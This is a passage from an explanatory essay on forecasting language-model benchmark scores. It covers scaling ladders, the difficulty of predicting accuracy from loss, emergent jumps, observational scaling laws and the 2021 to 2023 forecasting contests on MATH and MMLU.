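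Bhagia and colleagues suggest treating large fluctuations in a small model's results near the end of its training as an advance warning that the forecast may be wrong. Across ten benchmarks, fluctuation in the loss had a correlation of 0.82 with the error of the second step for the 7B model. Most of that correlation comes from WinoGrande, which was too noisy to be among the eight. Without it, the correlation over the other nine benchmarks drops to about 0.33.

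They also tried replacing the loss on the right answer with the loss on ordinary web text. The ARC-Challenge error for the 7B model fell from 10.4 points to 0.9, and the average error over all eight benchmarks fell to about 2 points, but the errors on MMLU and HellaSwag rose. Nobody could have known in advance which loss would suit which benchmark. A developer forecasting a single score has to pick one, and on ARC-Challenge the choice changed the error by more than nine points.

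The same ladder also produced score forecasts for a 32-billion-parameter model, which used about seven times the compute of the 7B model. The errors were larger overall but stayed within three points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa.

### Why accuracy is harder to predict than loss

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, argue that multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict because it depends on how a model divides probability among the wrong answers. A model that gives the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4 gets the question right if the wrong answers have 0.2 each, but gets it wrong if one of them has the full 0.6. The loss on the right answer doesn't measure this division, so a forecast of accuracy has to predict it as well.

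They measured how much this matters with five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For every question, they calculated the correlation between training compute and the model's score. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the right answer. Only 40% did when they rescaled the probabilities of the answer options to add up to one. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

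Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these disturbances don't cancel out across a thousand questions, because moving probability from one wrong answer to another matters only if one of them is close to overtaking the right answer. But they measured single questions, and the ladder's MMLU forecasts were within a point. A benchmark score can be predictable even when results on individual questions aren't, provided that the net effect of the wrong answers changes smoothly as models grow, as it evidently did on MMLU in the OLMo 2 family.

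Bhagia and colleagues tried to fix this by including the wrong answers in the loss, which cut the second step's average error from 3.6% to 2.75%. But the error of the complete forecast for the 7B model on MMLU rose from 0.6 to 9.0 points. The new loss varies so little that small errors in predicting it become large errors in the predicted score. On PIQA, a loss of 0.69 corresponds to guessing and a loss of 0.65 to 83% accuracy.

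### How often the relation is regular

A developer might publish a forecast for one benchmark because its scores happened to be predictable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined all 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested models in 2024. They counted a task as regular if its scores lay close to a straight line when plotted against a transformed loss, such as the exponential of the loss, but they set no numerical threshold for "close". They found 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, to be regular. On the rest, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped around, showed no trend, or followed an S-curve.

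Because of the last group, the 39% figure underestimates how often forecasting can work. Lourie and colleagues count an S-curve as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate from its flat lower end, but Meta and the ladder both fitted S-curves. Some of the other tasks may also look irregular because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one team's models showed no trend, while a second team's models, which differed more in loss, showed a clearer one.

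Lourie and colleagues' comparison of set-ups is harder to dismiss. Ten of the tasks also appear in a second study, which trained models on some of the same text but differed in architecture, prompts and test format. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell irregularly in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, which offered a different number of answer options. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, the ranking of two training datasets reversed when Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on computer code instead of web text.

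The ladder did worst on ARC-Challenge, the benchmark that Meta chose to show. Whether a score is predictable seems to depend on the whole set-up, so one developer's good forecast is little evidence that another can forecast the same benchmark.

### Sudden jumps

On some tasks, models below a certain size do no better than chance and larger ones suddenly do well. Wei and colleagues described many such cases in 2022 and called them emergent abilities. If abilities appear without warning, no curve fitted to small models can predict them.

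Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from the metric. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and earns a point only if all ten are right. If a model's accuracy on each token rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, and the tokens are independent, its score goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. A test of a hundred questions would probably show no correct answers at first and then a sudden jump. Partial credit would reveal the steady improvement. So would many more attempts per question, which is the method OpenAI used to measure very low pass rates on HumanEval.

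The reply is of limited use to a forecaster because the published score uses the strict metric. A forecaster can predict the accuracy per token and convert it to that metric, but the conversion magnifies errors. For a ten-token answer, if the forecast per token is 90% and the true figure is 92%, the predicted score is 35% and the actual score is 43%.

The metric doesn't explain every jump either. Lourie and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which some breakthroughs persisted under other metrics, and Schaeffer and colleagues mention a claim that scores become predictable only once the loss has fallen below a threshold. The OLMo 2 models provide a clear example of a jump that a ladder could not have predicted. When the testers listed the options and asked for a letter, both models scored at chance early in training and then improved rapidly, at the same point on every task. The jump came after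 about 70,000 training steps for the 7B model and 20,000 for the 13B model, or roughly 1.2 × 10^22 and 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Two runs can't establish a threshold, but the largest ladder run used only 2 × 10^21 FLOP, far less than either model had used when its scores jumped.

Bhagia and colleagues could still predict the final MMLU scores in this format to within half a point, by fitting the S-curve to the target models' own results after the jump. For the 7B model, that meant waiting until training was half done. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a method that needs less compute. It gives models hints of varying strength so that even small ones get some questions right. It then fits a single function of compute and hint strength to all the results, and uses the function's value with no hints to forecast scores on the ordinary benchmark. This assumes that hints and compute combine in the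 same way in large models as in small ones.

### Is one step better than two?

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, dispute that benchmark scores are unreliable to forecast. Working at Apple, they trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted accuracy Q directly to compute:

−ln Q = A / C^α

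For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled Q so that random guessing scores zero. The formula resembles OpenAI's for HumanEval, but it takes the logarithm of the overall score instead of averaging the logarithms of the scores on separate problems, so it yields the published number.

They fitted it on runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and tested it on larger ones. The average error across twelve benchmarks was 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a science test, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The error on ARC-Challenge was 0.7. A more flexible curve with a bend had a larger average error, 2.5 points, but was more accurate on six of the twelve benchmarks.

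Krajewski and colleagues conclude that one step extrapolates better than two because errors can't compound, whereas Bhagia and colleagues had found a single step less robust. Differences between the formulas probably explain much of the disagreement. The ladder's one-step version had seven constants to fit to only 16 finished models, while the Apple formula has two constants. Two steps also provide more data to fit, since each run yields many pairs of loss and accuracy as it trains. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) uses such pairs to fit accuracy on 14 benchmarks to losses on several validation texts, and reports low errors. Using several texts might also make a forecast less sensitive to the developer's choice of text.

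The Apple result is encouraging, but its largest models had at most 6.7 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The other forecasts covered much greater distances:

| Forecast | Target's compute relative to the largest small run | Published error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, loss | at least 10,000x | no figure |
| Llama 3 405B, ARC-Challenge | 3,800x | no figure |
| GPT-4, part of HumanEval | at least 1,000x | no figure |
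| OLMo 2 32B, three less noisy benchmarks | about 590x | within 3 points |
| OLMo 2 13B, eight benchmarks | about 200x | 4.2 points on average |
| OLMo 2 7B, eight benchmarks | about 80x | 3.8 points on average |
| Krajewski and colleagues, twelve benchmarks | up to 6.7x | 2.0 points on average |

The evidence for the longest extrapolations comes from the statements and charts of two companies that chose which results to show. Where numbers are available, the errors are larger for longer extrapolations, although the rows cover different benchmarks and methods.

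### Training and computation that the small runs leave out

All these forecasts are for models that have only been through pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. The OLMo 2 forecasts also exclude the second stage of pre-training, in which the developers finish on selected data. Such a stage can affect small and large models very differently. When Meta ended the training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with practice problems for GSM8K, the model's score on that benchmark improved by 24%. The same treatment barely changed the 405-billion-parameter model's score, so a forecast that assumed the same gain would have been far too high.

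Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, comes later still. In 2023 a forecaster could largely ignore it, because OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after it. Reasoning models' scores depend much more on reinforcement learning and on computation at run time.

Krajewski and colleagues extend their formula to a simple use of run-time computation, in which a model tries a problem k times and the problem counts as solved if any attempt works. On HumanEval, the negative logarithm of the success rate falls as a power of k, and falls faster for models with more training compute. When fitted on smaller models and at most 32 attempts, the extended formula was off by an average of 2.8 points on the remaining combinations of training compute and attempts. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the usual law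 of this kind needs a separate starting success rate for each model and benchmark, and uses a statistical model from educational testing instead. Repeated attempts are only a partial guide to published scores, because most benchmarks accept one answer, and thinking at length about one answer uses computation differently from trying many times.

### What outsiders can do

The method requires the target model's training compute and a set of smaller models trained with the same recipe. Outsiders rarely have either. OpenAI, for example, did not publish GPT-4's size or training compute.

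*Retrospective on 'GPT-4 Predictions' After the Release of GPT-4*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an outsider's attempt to forecast the model's performance. The forecast depended on two assumptions, that GPT-4 would contain no major algorithmic advance and that MMLU scores rise in a straight line as the loss falls. It predicted a loss of 1.87 per word. The post later puts the true figure at about 1.85, but that is an estimate worked out from GPT-4's MMLU score of 86.4%, using the same data that had linked loss to MMLU in the first place. Without a published loss on comparable text, the prediction could not be checked independently. An outsider who wants to fit a forecast to measured results has to use public models from many developers, which don't share the single recipe that makes a developer's own forecasts possible.

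## Predicting scores from many public models at once

Public models are trained with many different recipes, so a single curve of score against compute fits them poorly. Ruan and colleagues assumed that developers differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into a few general capabilities, and that equally capable models get similar scores whoever trained them. If so, a forecaster can leave out compute and predict a model's score on a hard task from its scores on simpler tests. Ruan and colleagues call the resulting curves observational scaling laws because they are fitted to observations of existing models, without new training runs.

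### From eight scores to three numbers

They started with a table of 77 base models (models that have only been pre-trained) from 21 families. Each row held one model's scores on eight benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, GSM8K, HumanEval, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to), and XWinograd (the same task in several languages).

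Principal component analysis reduces each model's eight scores to a few numbers. It subtracts each benchmark's average, then finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models, called the first component. Each later component is the weighted sum that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation. In this table, the first component captures nearly 80% of the variation, measured by squared differences between models, and the first three together capture about 97%.

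The first component is close to a general measure of ability. All its weights are positive, from 0.55 for GSM8K down to 0.08 for TruthfulQA. Ruan and colleagues didn't rescale the benchmarks, so those with more widely spread scores count for more. The second component is higher for models that do well at mathematics and code relative to everyday text, and the third depends mostly on HumanEval.

This component is the capability measure that, within a family, follows a straight line in log compute:

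first component = θ × log₁₀(C) + ν

Each family has its own θ and ν. The lines explain over 90% of the variation in every family shown, although Llama 2's line is fitted to only three points. The slopes differ a lot, with a tenfold increase in compute adding 0.52 to the component for Llama 2 but only 0.13 for OPT, an older Meta family. Part of the gap may arise because the component is a sum of raw scores, and models score near the guessing level on tests such as MMLU until they are fairly large. If so, a line fitted to a family's weakest models would underestimate its stronger ones.

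### From three numbers to a harder task

The last step is the familiar S-curve. Ruan and colleagues fit the log-odds of the score on the target task as a weighted sum of the three components plus a constant. Since each component is itself a weighted sum of benchmark scores, the whole fit can be written in terms of those scores. For GSM8K answered with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples in the prompt show the reasoning as well as the answer, the published formula is

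log-odds = 5.03 × MMLU + 2.04 × ARC-Challenge − 0.10 × HellaSwag + 0.96 × WinoGrande + 1.75 × TruthfulQA − 2.39 × XWinograd + 2.58 × HumanEval − 4.77

with each score between 0 and 1. (They removed GSM8K from the inputs here, since it would make the prediction trivial.) The scores of Llama 2 70B give log-odds of 0.42, or a predicted score of 60%. The negative weight on XWinograd doesn't mean that understanding pronouns harms arithmetic. The benchmarks rise and fall together, so the fit can use one to correct for another, and single weights have little meaning.

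The result can also be expressed as the compute a Llama 2 model would need for the same predicted score. On that scale the formula becomes 2.04 × log₁₀(C/10^21) − 5.53, which gives 61% for the compute that Llama 2 70B used. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model trained partly on synthetic text, used about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, but its benchmark scores lead to a prediction of 69% on GSM8K. A Llama 2 model would need about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP for that score, more than fifty times as much, so a curve based on compute alone would badly underestimate Phi-2. Ruan and colleagues suspect that some of this apparent efficiency comes from leaving out the compute used to produce the synthetic text.

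### Tests on stronger models

They tested the method by fitting it on weaker models and predicting the scores of stronger ones. The usual cut-off was the compute of Llama 2 7B, 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which left 47 models for fitting and 30 for testing. For arithmetic tasks they lowered the cut-off to a quarter of that, because too many of the models below the usual cut-off could already solve them.

Four of the tasks were on Wei and colleagues' 2022 list of emergent abilities. The others were GSM8K with different prompting methods. Ruan and colleagues report mean squared errors. The table shows the square roots of those errors in percentage points, which give large misses more weight than a plain average would. The last two columns add models released after the method was published.

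| Task | From other benchmarks | From compute | From other benchmarks, later models added | From compute, later models added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 5 | 11 | 6 | 11 |
| Questions in Persian | 4 | 10 | 6 | 14 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 13 | 27 | 11 | 25 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 11 | 33 | 10 | 35 |
| GSM8K, direct answers | 3 | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| GSM8K, chain of thought | 7 | 19 | 8 | 21 |
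| GSM8K, chain of thought and a vote over five answers | 7 | 19 | 8 | 21 |

Scores on other benchmarks predicted performance on every task better than compute did, usually with less than half the error. The comparison isn't exact because the compute results leave out models whose compute is unknown, such as Mistral 7B. On tasks where ability had seemed to appear suddenly, performance followed a steep but smooth curve. Earlier analyses often had only about five models spread over several orders of magnitude of compute, which made a steep curve look like a jump.

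The choice of three components is somewhat suspect because Ruan and colleagues made it partly on the grounds that three gave the best predictions in most of their experiments, so the test results influenced the method. With one or two components, the error on three-digit subtraction would have been 60 points, and with four it would have been 22. On GSM8K with chain of thought, using four components instead of three raises the error from 7 points to 17. A forecaster who had to choose before seeing the results could easily have had much larger errors than those in the table.

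Some predictions failed. On a task that requires transcription into the phonetic alphabet, the error was 31 points, about the same as when predicting from model size alone. Ruan and colleagues think the eight benchmarks may not cover the skill. When they used the normal cut-off for three-digit subtraction, predictions from compute were accurate to within about 5 points, and predictions from the other benchmarks to within 18.

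### GPT-4 as an agent

Ruan and colleagues could also apply the method to closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, because it needs only their benchmark scores. They predicted these models' scores on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks that require many actions in a row. They held out the top tenth of the models on each, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard. On a scale of 0 to 100, the errors were about 1.5 points on AgentBench and about 6 on AgentBoard.

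With so few test models, luck could account for much of this accuracy. When a fifth of the models were held out on AgentBench instead of a tenth, the predictions were somewhat too low.

The prediction also depends on how testers measured the input scores. HumanEval has the largest weight in the AgentBench formula, at 2.63. Ruan and colleagues measured a HumanEval score of 87% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, while OpenAI's technical report had listed 67.0% for GPT-4. Entering OpenAI's figure would lower the AgentBench prediction by about 11 points. Ruan and colleagues were right to use their own figure because they had tested the other models the same way, but a forecaster who collects scores from developers' announcements may not have scores measured consistently across models.

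### How much prompting will help

Elicitation was one of the six assumptions behind a score forecast, and here the method has something useful to offer. Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve for GSM8K with direct answers and another with chain of thought. The gap between them is the predicted gain from the better prompt:

| Compute of a Llama 2 model (FLOP) | Direct answers | Chain of thought | Gain (points) |
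|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4 × 10^22 | 6% | 17% | 10 |
| 8.4 × 10^23 | 17% | 61% | 44 |
| 8.4 × 10^24 | 38% | 92% | 54 |

Someone who tested only small models would see a gain of about ten points and might add the same amount to a forecast for a much larger model. According to the fitted curves, that would be far too little. In the tests on stronger models, the chain-of-thought curve was off by about 7 points, much less than the 44-point gain in the middle row.

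Voting over several answers added less. Ruan and colleagues did not study more intensive uses of run-time computation, which they list as future work.

Such curves predicted GSM8K scores about as accurately when fitted to 12 well-chosen models as when fitted to all 47, but randomly chosen sets of models did much worse.

### The registered check

In May 2024 Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas and promised to test them on new models after four months. They did so with 20 later models from eight families, collected by 1 September. One was Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 450 times the compute of the largest model normally used for fitting.

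The formulas held up fairly well. Adding the later models raised the errors on five of the seven tasks in the first table, by between half a point and two and a half points, and lowered them slightly on the two arithmetic tasks. These errors cover both the old and new test models, so where they rose, the error for the new models alone was larger. For direct answers to GSM8K, the error went from 3 to 5 points, so the error for the later models alone must have been about 7 points if all 30 old and 20 new models counted. Ruan and colleagues concede that this prediction was "a bit off".

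This test is better evidence than the first round because it was registered, but the registration wasn't perfectly strict. In July 2024, after some of the later models had come out, the researchers corrected a minor problem that slightly changed their numbers.

The researchers also tried three harder benchmarks from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of test results for open models. Their predictions were off by about 3 points on GPQA, 5 on the hardest problems of MATH (competition mathematics) and 4 on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). Predictions from compute were off by 5, 11 and 16 points. They fitted these curves after the new models were out, so they had not registered the predictions in advance. They also left out two other benchmarks because open models still did too poorly on them. The method needs at least a few models that score above chance,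 which a very hard new benchmark may not have.

### Why this is not yet a forecast

The registered check tested whether the relation between benchmarks stayed the same. To predict Llama 3.1 405B's score on a harder task, Ruan and colleagues needed its scores on the other benchmarks, and by then the model was already public, so anyone could have run the harder task directly. The method can replace an expensive test, but it does not predict when a model with better scores will arrive.

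It can forecast future models within a family by using the family's line to convert planned compute into capability. This requires that several models in the family are already out and that the developer keeps the same recipe. Ruan and colleagues found that extrapolating well from a single family usually took at least five models. Even then, the two families they tried, Qwen1.5 and OPT, each gave accurate predictions on one task and poor ones on another.

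To forecast the state of the art on a date, the forecaster has to add a time trend:

1. estimate the capability of the best model at several past dates;
2. extend that series to the target date;
3. put the result into the S-curve for the benchmark.

Pimpale and colleagues tested a two-step forecast of this kind, from release date to capability and from capability to score.

The time trend can easily add more error than the S-curve. Suppose the best model scores 20% on GSM8K with chain of thought, and capability grows as if a Llama 2 model's compute were rising 15x a year. Log-odds then rise by 2.04 × log₁₀ 15 = 2.40 a year, and the forecast for the following year is 73%. With 5x growth, the forecast is 51%. This 22-point difference is about three times the error that Ruan and colleagues found for this curve. Their results measure the accuracy of step 3, and a forecaster could match that accuracy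 and still be badly wrong about the score on a given date.

Longer forecasts are also difficult because the capability measure has a maximum. It is a sum of benchmark scores, none of which can exceed 100%. A model with perfect scores on all seven inputs to the AgentBench formula would get a predicted AgentBench score of about 62%, and further progress could not raise that prediction. Once the best models are near the top of the input benchmarks, the forecaster has to replace those benchmarks with harder ones and refit everything, or use a scale that links easy and hard tests, as Epoch AI's capability index does.

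Leaked test questions would cause errors in the other direction. If a model's training text contained the answers to MMLU, its MMLU score would overstate its ability, and the prediction for other tasks would probably be too high. Ruan and colleagues don't correct for this.

### Predicting a model before it exists

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, set out to remove the need for a finished model. Their aim is to predict how a large model, say one with 70 billion parameters, will score when only smaller members of its family are available. Like Ruan and colleagues, they assume that a few hidden skills determine all benchmark scores. Each skill depends on the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

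skill = α + β₁ × log N + β₂ × log D + β₃ × log N × log D

The three β values are the same for every family, and only α differs. α covers everything that makes a developer's models better or worse than their size suggests, such as data quality. One small model is enough to estimate α, whereas Ruan and colleagues' approach needs several models to find a family's slope. Using N and D separately also distinguishes a small model trained on a lot of text from a large one trained on little, even when both used the same compute.

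*Sloth* makes a stronger assumption by using the same slope for all developers. If some developers' methods improve faster with scale than others', a shared slope will be wrong for both. The very different slopes of Llama 2 and OPT don't rule this assumption out, because they apply to sums of raw scores. *Sloth* puts an S-curve between skill and score, which allows for slow progress near the guessing level.

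Maia Polo and colleagues tested their method, *Sloth*, on scores for 30 model families across twelve benchmarks, predicting each family in turn from a fit based mostly on the others. They report errors similar to or lower than those of a comparison method that also uses model size and training tokens. This is a fair test of whether a pattern carries over from one developer to another, but a weaker test of forecasting, because the other families can include models released after the one being tested. They avoided the most obvious cases by, for example, not testing Llama 2 when Llama 3 was in the fit. A forecaster using *Sloth* would still need to know how large the next model will be, how much text its developer will train it on and when it will come out.

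### The best score at a given compute

Most fitted curves describe a typical model, but forecasts of the state of the art concern the best one. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates a high quantile of benchmark scores for each amount of pre-training compute, meaning a score that only a small share of models with that compute exceed. It again fits an S-curve, using about 5,000 existing results and 2,000 new ones. Because the data include models that were trained further after pre-training, the curve shows what developers could achieve with current methods, not just with pre-training.

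On most tasks this upper edge stayed in about the same place over time, which helps forecasts that extrapolate from compute. This is a little surprising, because most of the estimates in the second section imply that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of several each year. The best score at a fixed compute should therefore rise on every task. One possible explanation is that the gains are concentrated in certain skills.

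Mathematical reasoning was the notable exception, because its upper edge kept rising. Zhang and colleagues attribute this rise to better training methods. A curve fitted to older models would therefore tend to underestimate the mathematics scores of the best newer models, even with the correct compute figure.

The registered check could not have detected this problem in reasoning models, because it ended just before they arrived and covered only base models. Reinforcement learning might raise a model's scores on mathematics and code much more than on everyday knowledge. The old weights between benchmarks would then be wrong, and before relying on the curves, a forecaster would have to refit them on reasoning models.

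## Forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores, 2021 to 2023

Mathematics scores had already exceeded forecasts in 2022, before reasoning models existed, and this time people had recorded their forecasts in advance. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of these, MATH and MMLU, test language models, and Steinhardt had helped create both.

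*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, with 5,000 set aside for testing. A model has to produce the final answer, so guessing adds very little to its score. Six university students each tried 20 problems. One who disliked mathematics solved 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 90%. The best language model at the time scored 6.9%.

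Random guessing yields a score of about 25% on MMLU. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues estimated in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) that specialists in the benchmark's 57 subjects would score about 90%. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9%, and a version with further training had reached 53.9% by the time of the contest.

### The 2021 contest

Steinhardt used Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters based on how accurate their probabilities are. Between 60 and 70 people competed for prizes of $5,000 per benchmark. The other two benchmarks tested vision. Adversarial CIFAR-10 tests whether a program can recognise small pictures with tiny changes designed to fool it, and Something Something v2 tests whether it can recognise actions in videos.

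| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Result minus forecast (points) | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | No |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | Yes |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | Yes |

With a calibrated crowd, two or more of four independent outcomes would fall outside the 90% intervals about once in twenty tries. These four weren't independent, because MATH and MMLU scores tend to rise together. The crowd's point forecasts were only slightly better than assuming no change. Their error was 13% smaller on MATH, and 24% smaller on MMLU if the earlier MMLU record was 53.9%.

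The MATH result came out on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. One day earlier, the best published score was 6.9%, and the crowd's forecast would have been about six points too high. But the timing alone doesn't explain the error, because the crowd had also predicted 21% for June 2023, when the record was 69.6%. It had predicted 52% for 2025, a level that the June 2022 result nearly reached three years early.

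The published record also understated what existing models could do. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022), which reported the 50.3%, also reported a score of 19.1% for davinci-002, a model OpenAI had already made public. That was nearly three times the published record.

### Small prizes and a narrow interface

The contest's design may partly explain the forecasters' errors. Prizes averaged only about $20 per person for each question, and Hypermind's interface limited how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities on some questions, which would make their intervals too narrow.

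The interface's limit on spread may explain part of the MMLU miss. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, later gave a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have put the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. But on MATH he hadn't used all the spread the interface allowed, and he thought the 50.3% result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even with a more flexible interface.

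Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and a particular interest in AI. They forecast the MATH score for 2026, using software that put no limits on the distribution. A score of 50.3% was around their 75th percentile, so they gave only about a one-in-four chance that the 2026 record would be higher. Since a record can't fall, their probability of passing 50.3% by 2022 was at most that, and presumably much lower. Low pay and the interface can't explain that forecast.

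No comparable forecasts from AI researchers exist for 2021. Steinhardt was surprised at how high the crowd's forecast for 2025 was, and he suspected that most researchers would have predicted even less progress than he did. He based this suspicion mostly on informal conversations, which are much weaker evidence than recorded forecasts.

### What a scaling forecast would have predicted

In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues made a scaling-based forecast for MATH. They trained four sizes of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, on mathematics exercises. Accuracy rose from 5.4% with 100 million parameters to 6.9% with 15 times as many, or about 1.3 points for every tenfold increase. They calculated that at this rate a model would need around 10^35 parameters to score 40%. They called that impractical and concluded that large gains would require new algorithms.

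A year later, Google's Minerva scored 50.3% with 5.4 × 10^11 parameters. The extrapolation had overestimated the required size by a factor of more than 10^23. Part of the error came from assuming a straight line. An S-curve through the smallest and largest GPT-2 scores reaches 40% at about 10^19 parameters, which is still far too large but sixteen orders of magnitude below the straight-line estimate.

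The extrapolation does better at predicting the effect of size alone. If a forecaster in 2021 had known that Minerva would have 540 billion parameters, which nobody outside Google could have been sure of, the straight line would have given about 10% and the S-curve about 12%. PaLM, the general-purpose Google model of that size from which Minerva was built, scored 8.8%. But the best score on MATH was 50.3%, and both extrapolations were no better at predicting that than the crowd's forecast of 12.7%.

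The MMLU scores available gave little basis for fitting a curve. The three smaller GPT-3 models, with up to 13 billion parameters, scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. An S-curve with a floor at 25% can't pass through 24.9%, and if it is fitted to the 13-billion-parameter model's 26.0% and the largest model's 43.9%, its slope depends on the smaller model's one-point difference from chance.

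The forecast also depends heavily on the compute projection. The model that held the MMLU record in June 2022 had used about 1.8 times as much compute as GPT-3. With that figure, the S-curve predicts 56%, close to the crowd's 57.1% and eleven points below the result. But a forecaster in 2021 would have had to guess the figure, and a guess of 5x growth a year for two years would have led to a forecast of 96%, nearly thirty points too high. These calculations were also made in hindsight, and they assume that all the GPT-3 models were trained on the same amount of text. They give no reason to think a scaling forecast would have beaten the crowd in 2021 on either benchmark.

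The history of other benchmarks might have been more useful. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's publication. One example, chosen in hindsight, can't show how common such jumps are. But low scores on a new benchmark that few people have worked on are weak evidence that progress will be slow, and the MATH forecasts should have had much wider ranges.

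### Why MATH and MMLU rose

Google made Minerva by training PaLM further on scientific preprints and web pages that contained mathematics, taking care to preserve the formulas, which ordinary cleaning of web text often removes. The model then wrote out step-by-step solutions. For the highest scores, it solved each problem many times (64 for the largest model, 256 for the others), and the most common final answer counted as its choice. Lewkowycz and colleagues explain that this works because there are many ways to get a problem wrong but few ways to get it right. They tested three sizes:

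| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one solution | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

For the largest model, the extra training added about 25 points and voting added another 17. With voting, the smallest Minerva scored nearly three times as high as the largest PaLM. Size still mattered, because the same training added twice as many points to the 540-billion-parameter model as to the 8-billion-parameter one. But a forecast based on size alone left out the extra training and voting, which produced most of the gain.

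Forecasters could have anticipated the first of these. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that training on mathematics exercises let a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters match a GPT-3 model 130 times its size. The benefit of written solutions was much harder to foresee. When they asked the largest GPT-2 model to write out a solution before answering, its accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3%, probably because early mistakes caused errors in the rest of the solution. A forecaster who extrapolated from that result would have expected step-by-step answers to lower accuracy. Elicitation (assumption 5) changed, and its effect reversed as models improved.

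On MMLU, most of the improvement came from better general-purpose models. Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, raised the score to 60.0% in December 2021, and Chinchilla, also from DeepMind, raised it to 67.5% in March 2022. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models to find the best split of compute between parameters and data, and concluded that recent models were too big for the amount of text they had been trained on. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text.

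The score rose by 7.5 points from Gopher to Chinchilla, more than half of the rise from 53.9%, although a curve that relates scores to compute alone would have predicted no gain. The MMLU forecasts were therefore wrong partly because forecasters did not foresee better use of compute (assumption 2), whereas on MATH the main surprises were specialised training and elicitation.

### The second round

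Steinhardt (2022), in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, registered his own forecasts for June 2023, after he and his research group had spent an hour on them. For MATH, he listed ways to improve on Minerva and estimated how many points each might add. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, estimated how much each method had contributed to the new record of 69.6%, set by a version of GPT-4 with further training on mathematics.

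| Source of improvement | Expected gain (points) | Gain attributed afterwards (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A better way to combine answers than voting | 8, possibly 25 | none that counted |
| More mathematics training | about 5 | −1 |
| A better split between parameters and data | 4 | 4 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, possibly 10 | 8 |
| A larger model | about 2 | 5 |
| More general training data | not listed | 2 |

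The last column is guesswork because OpenAI hadn't published GPT-4's size or training data. Its figures add up to 18 points, while the record had risen by 19.3. Still, the list shows that he had identified most of the sources of the gain. He had forgotten that larger models usually get more training text, and that a new model could have less specialised training than the old one.

Steinhardt also estimated that the MATH record had risen 2.9 points a month since March 2021. At that rate, it would reach 85.1% in June 2023. He expected progress to slow to about 60% of that rate, which gave 71%, because records on other benchmarks had often levelled off after an early jump. He allowed a 12% chance of no significant progress, then moved his forecast slightly towards the Metaculus crowd's. His final median was 73%, with an 80% interval from 55% to 90%.

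For MMLU he relied more on past progress. He also noticed that Minerva was much better than Chinchilla at science and mathematics questions, and calculated that a model combining their strengths would already score 74.2%. His median for June 2023 was 82%. The forecasts in July 2022 compare as follows with the results:

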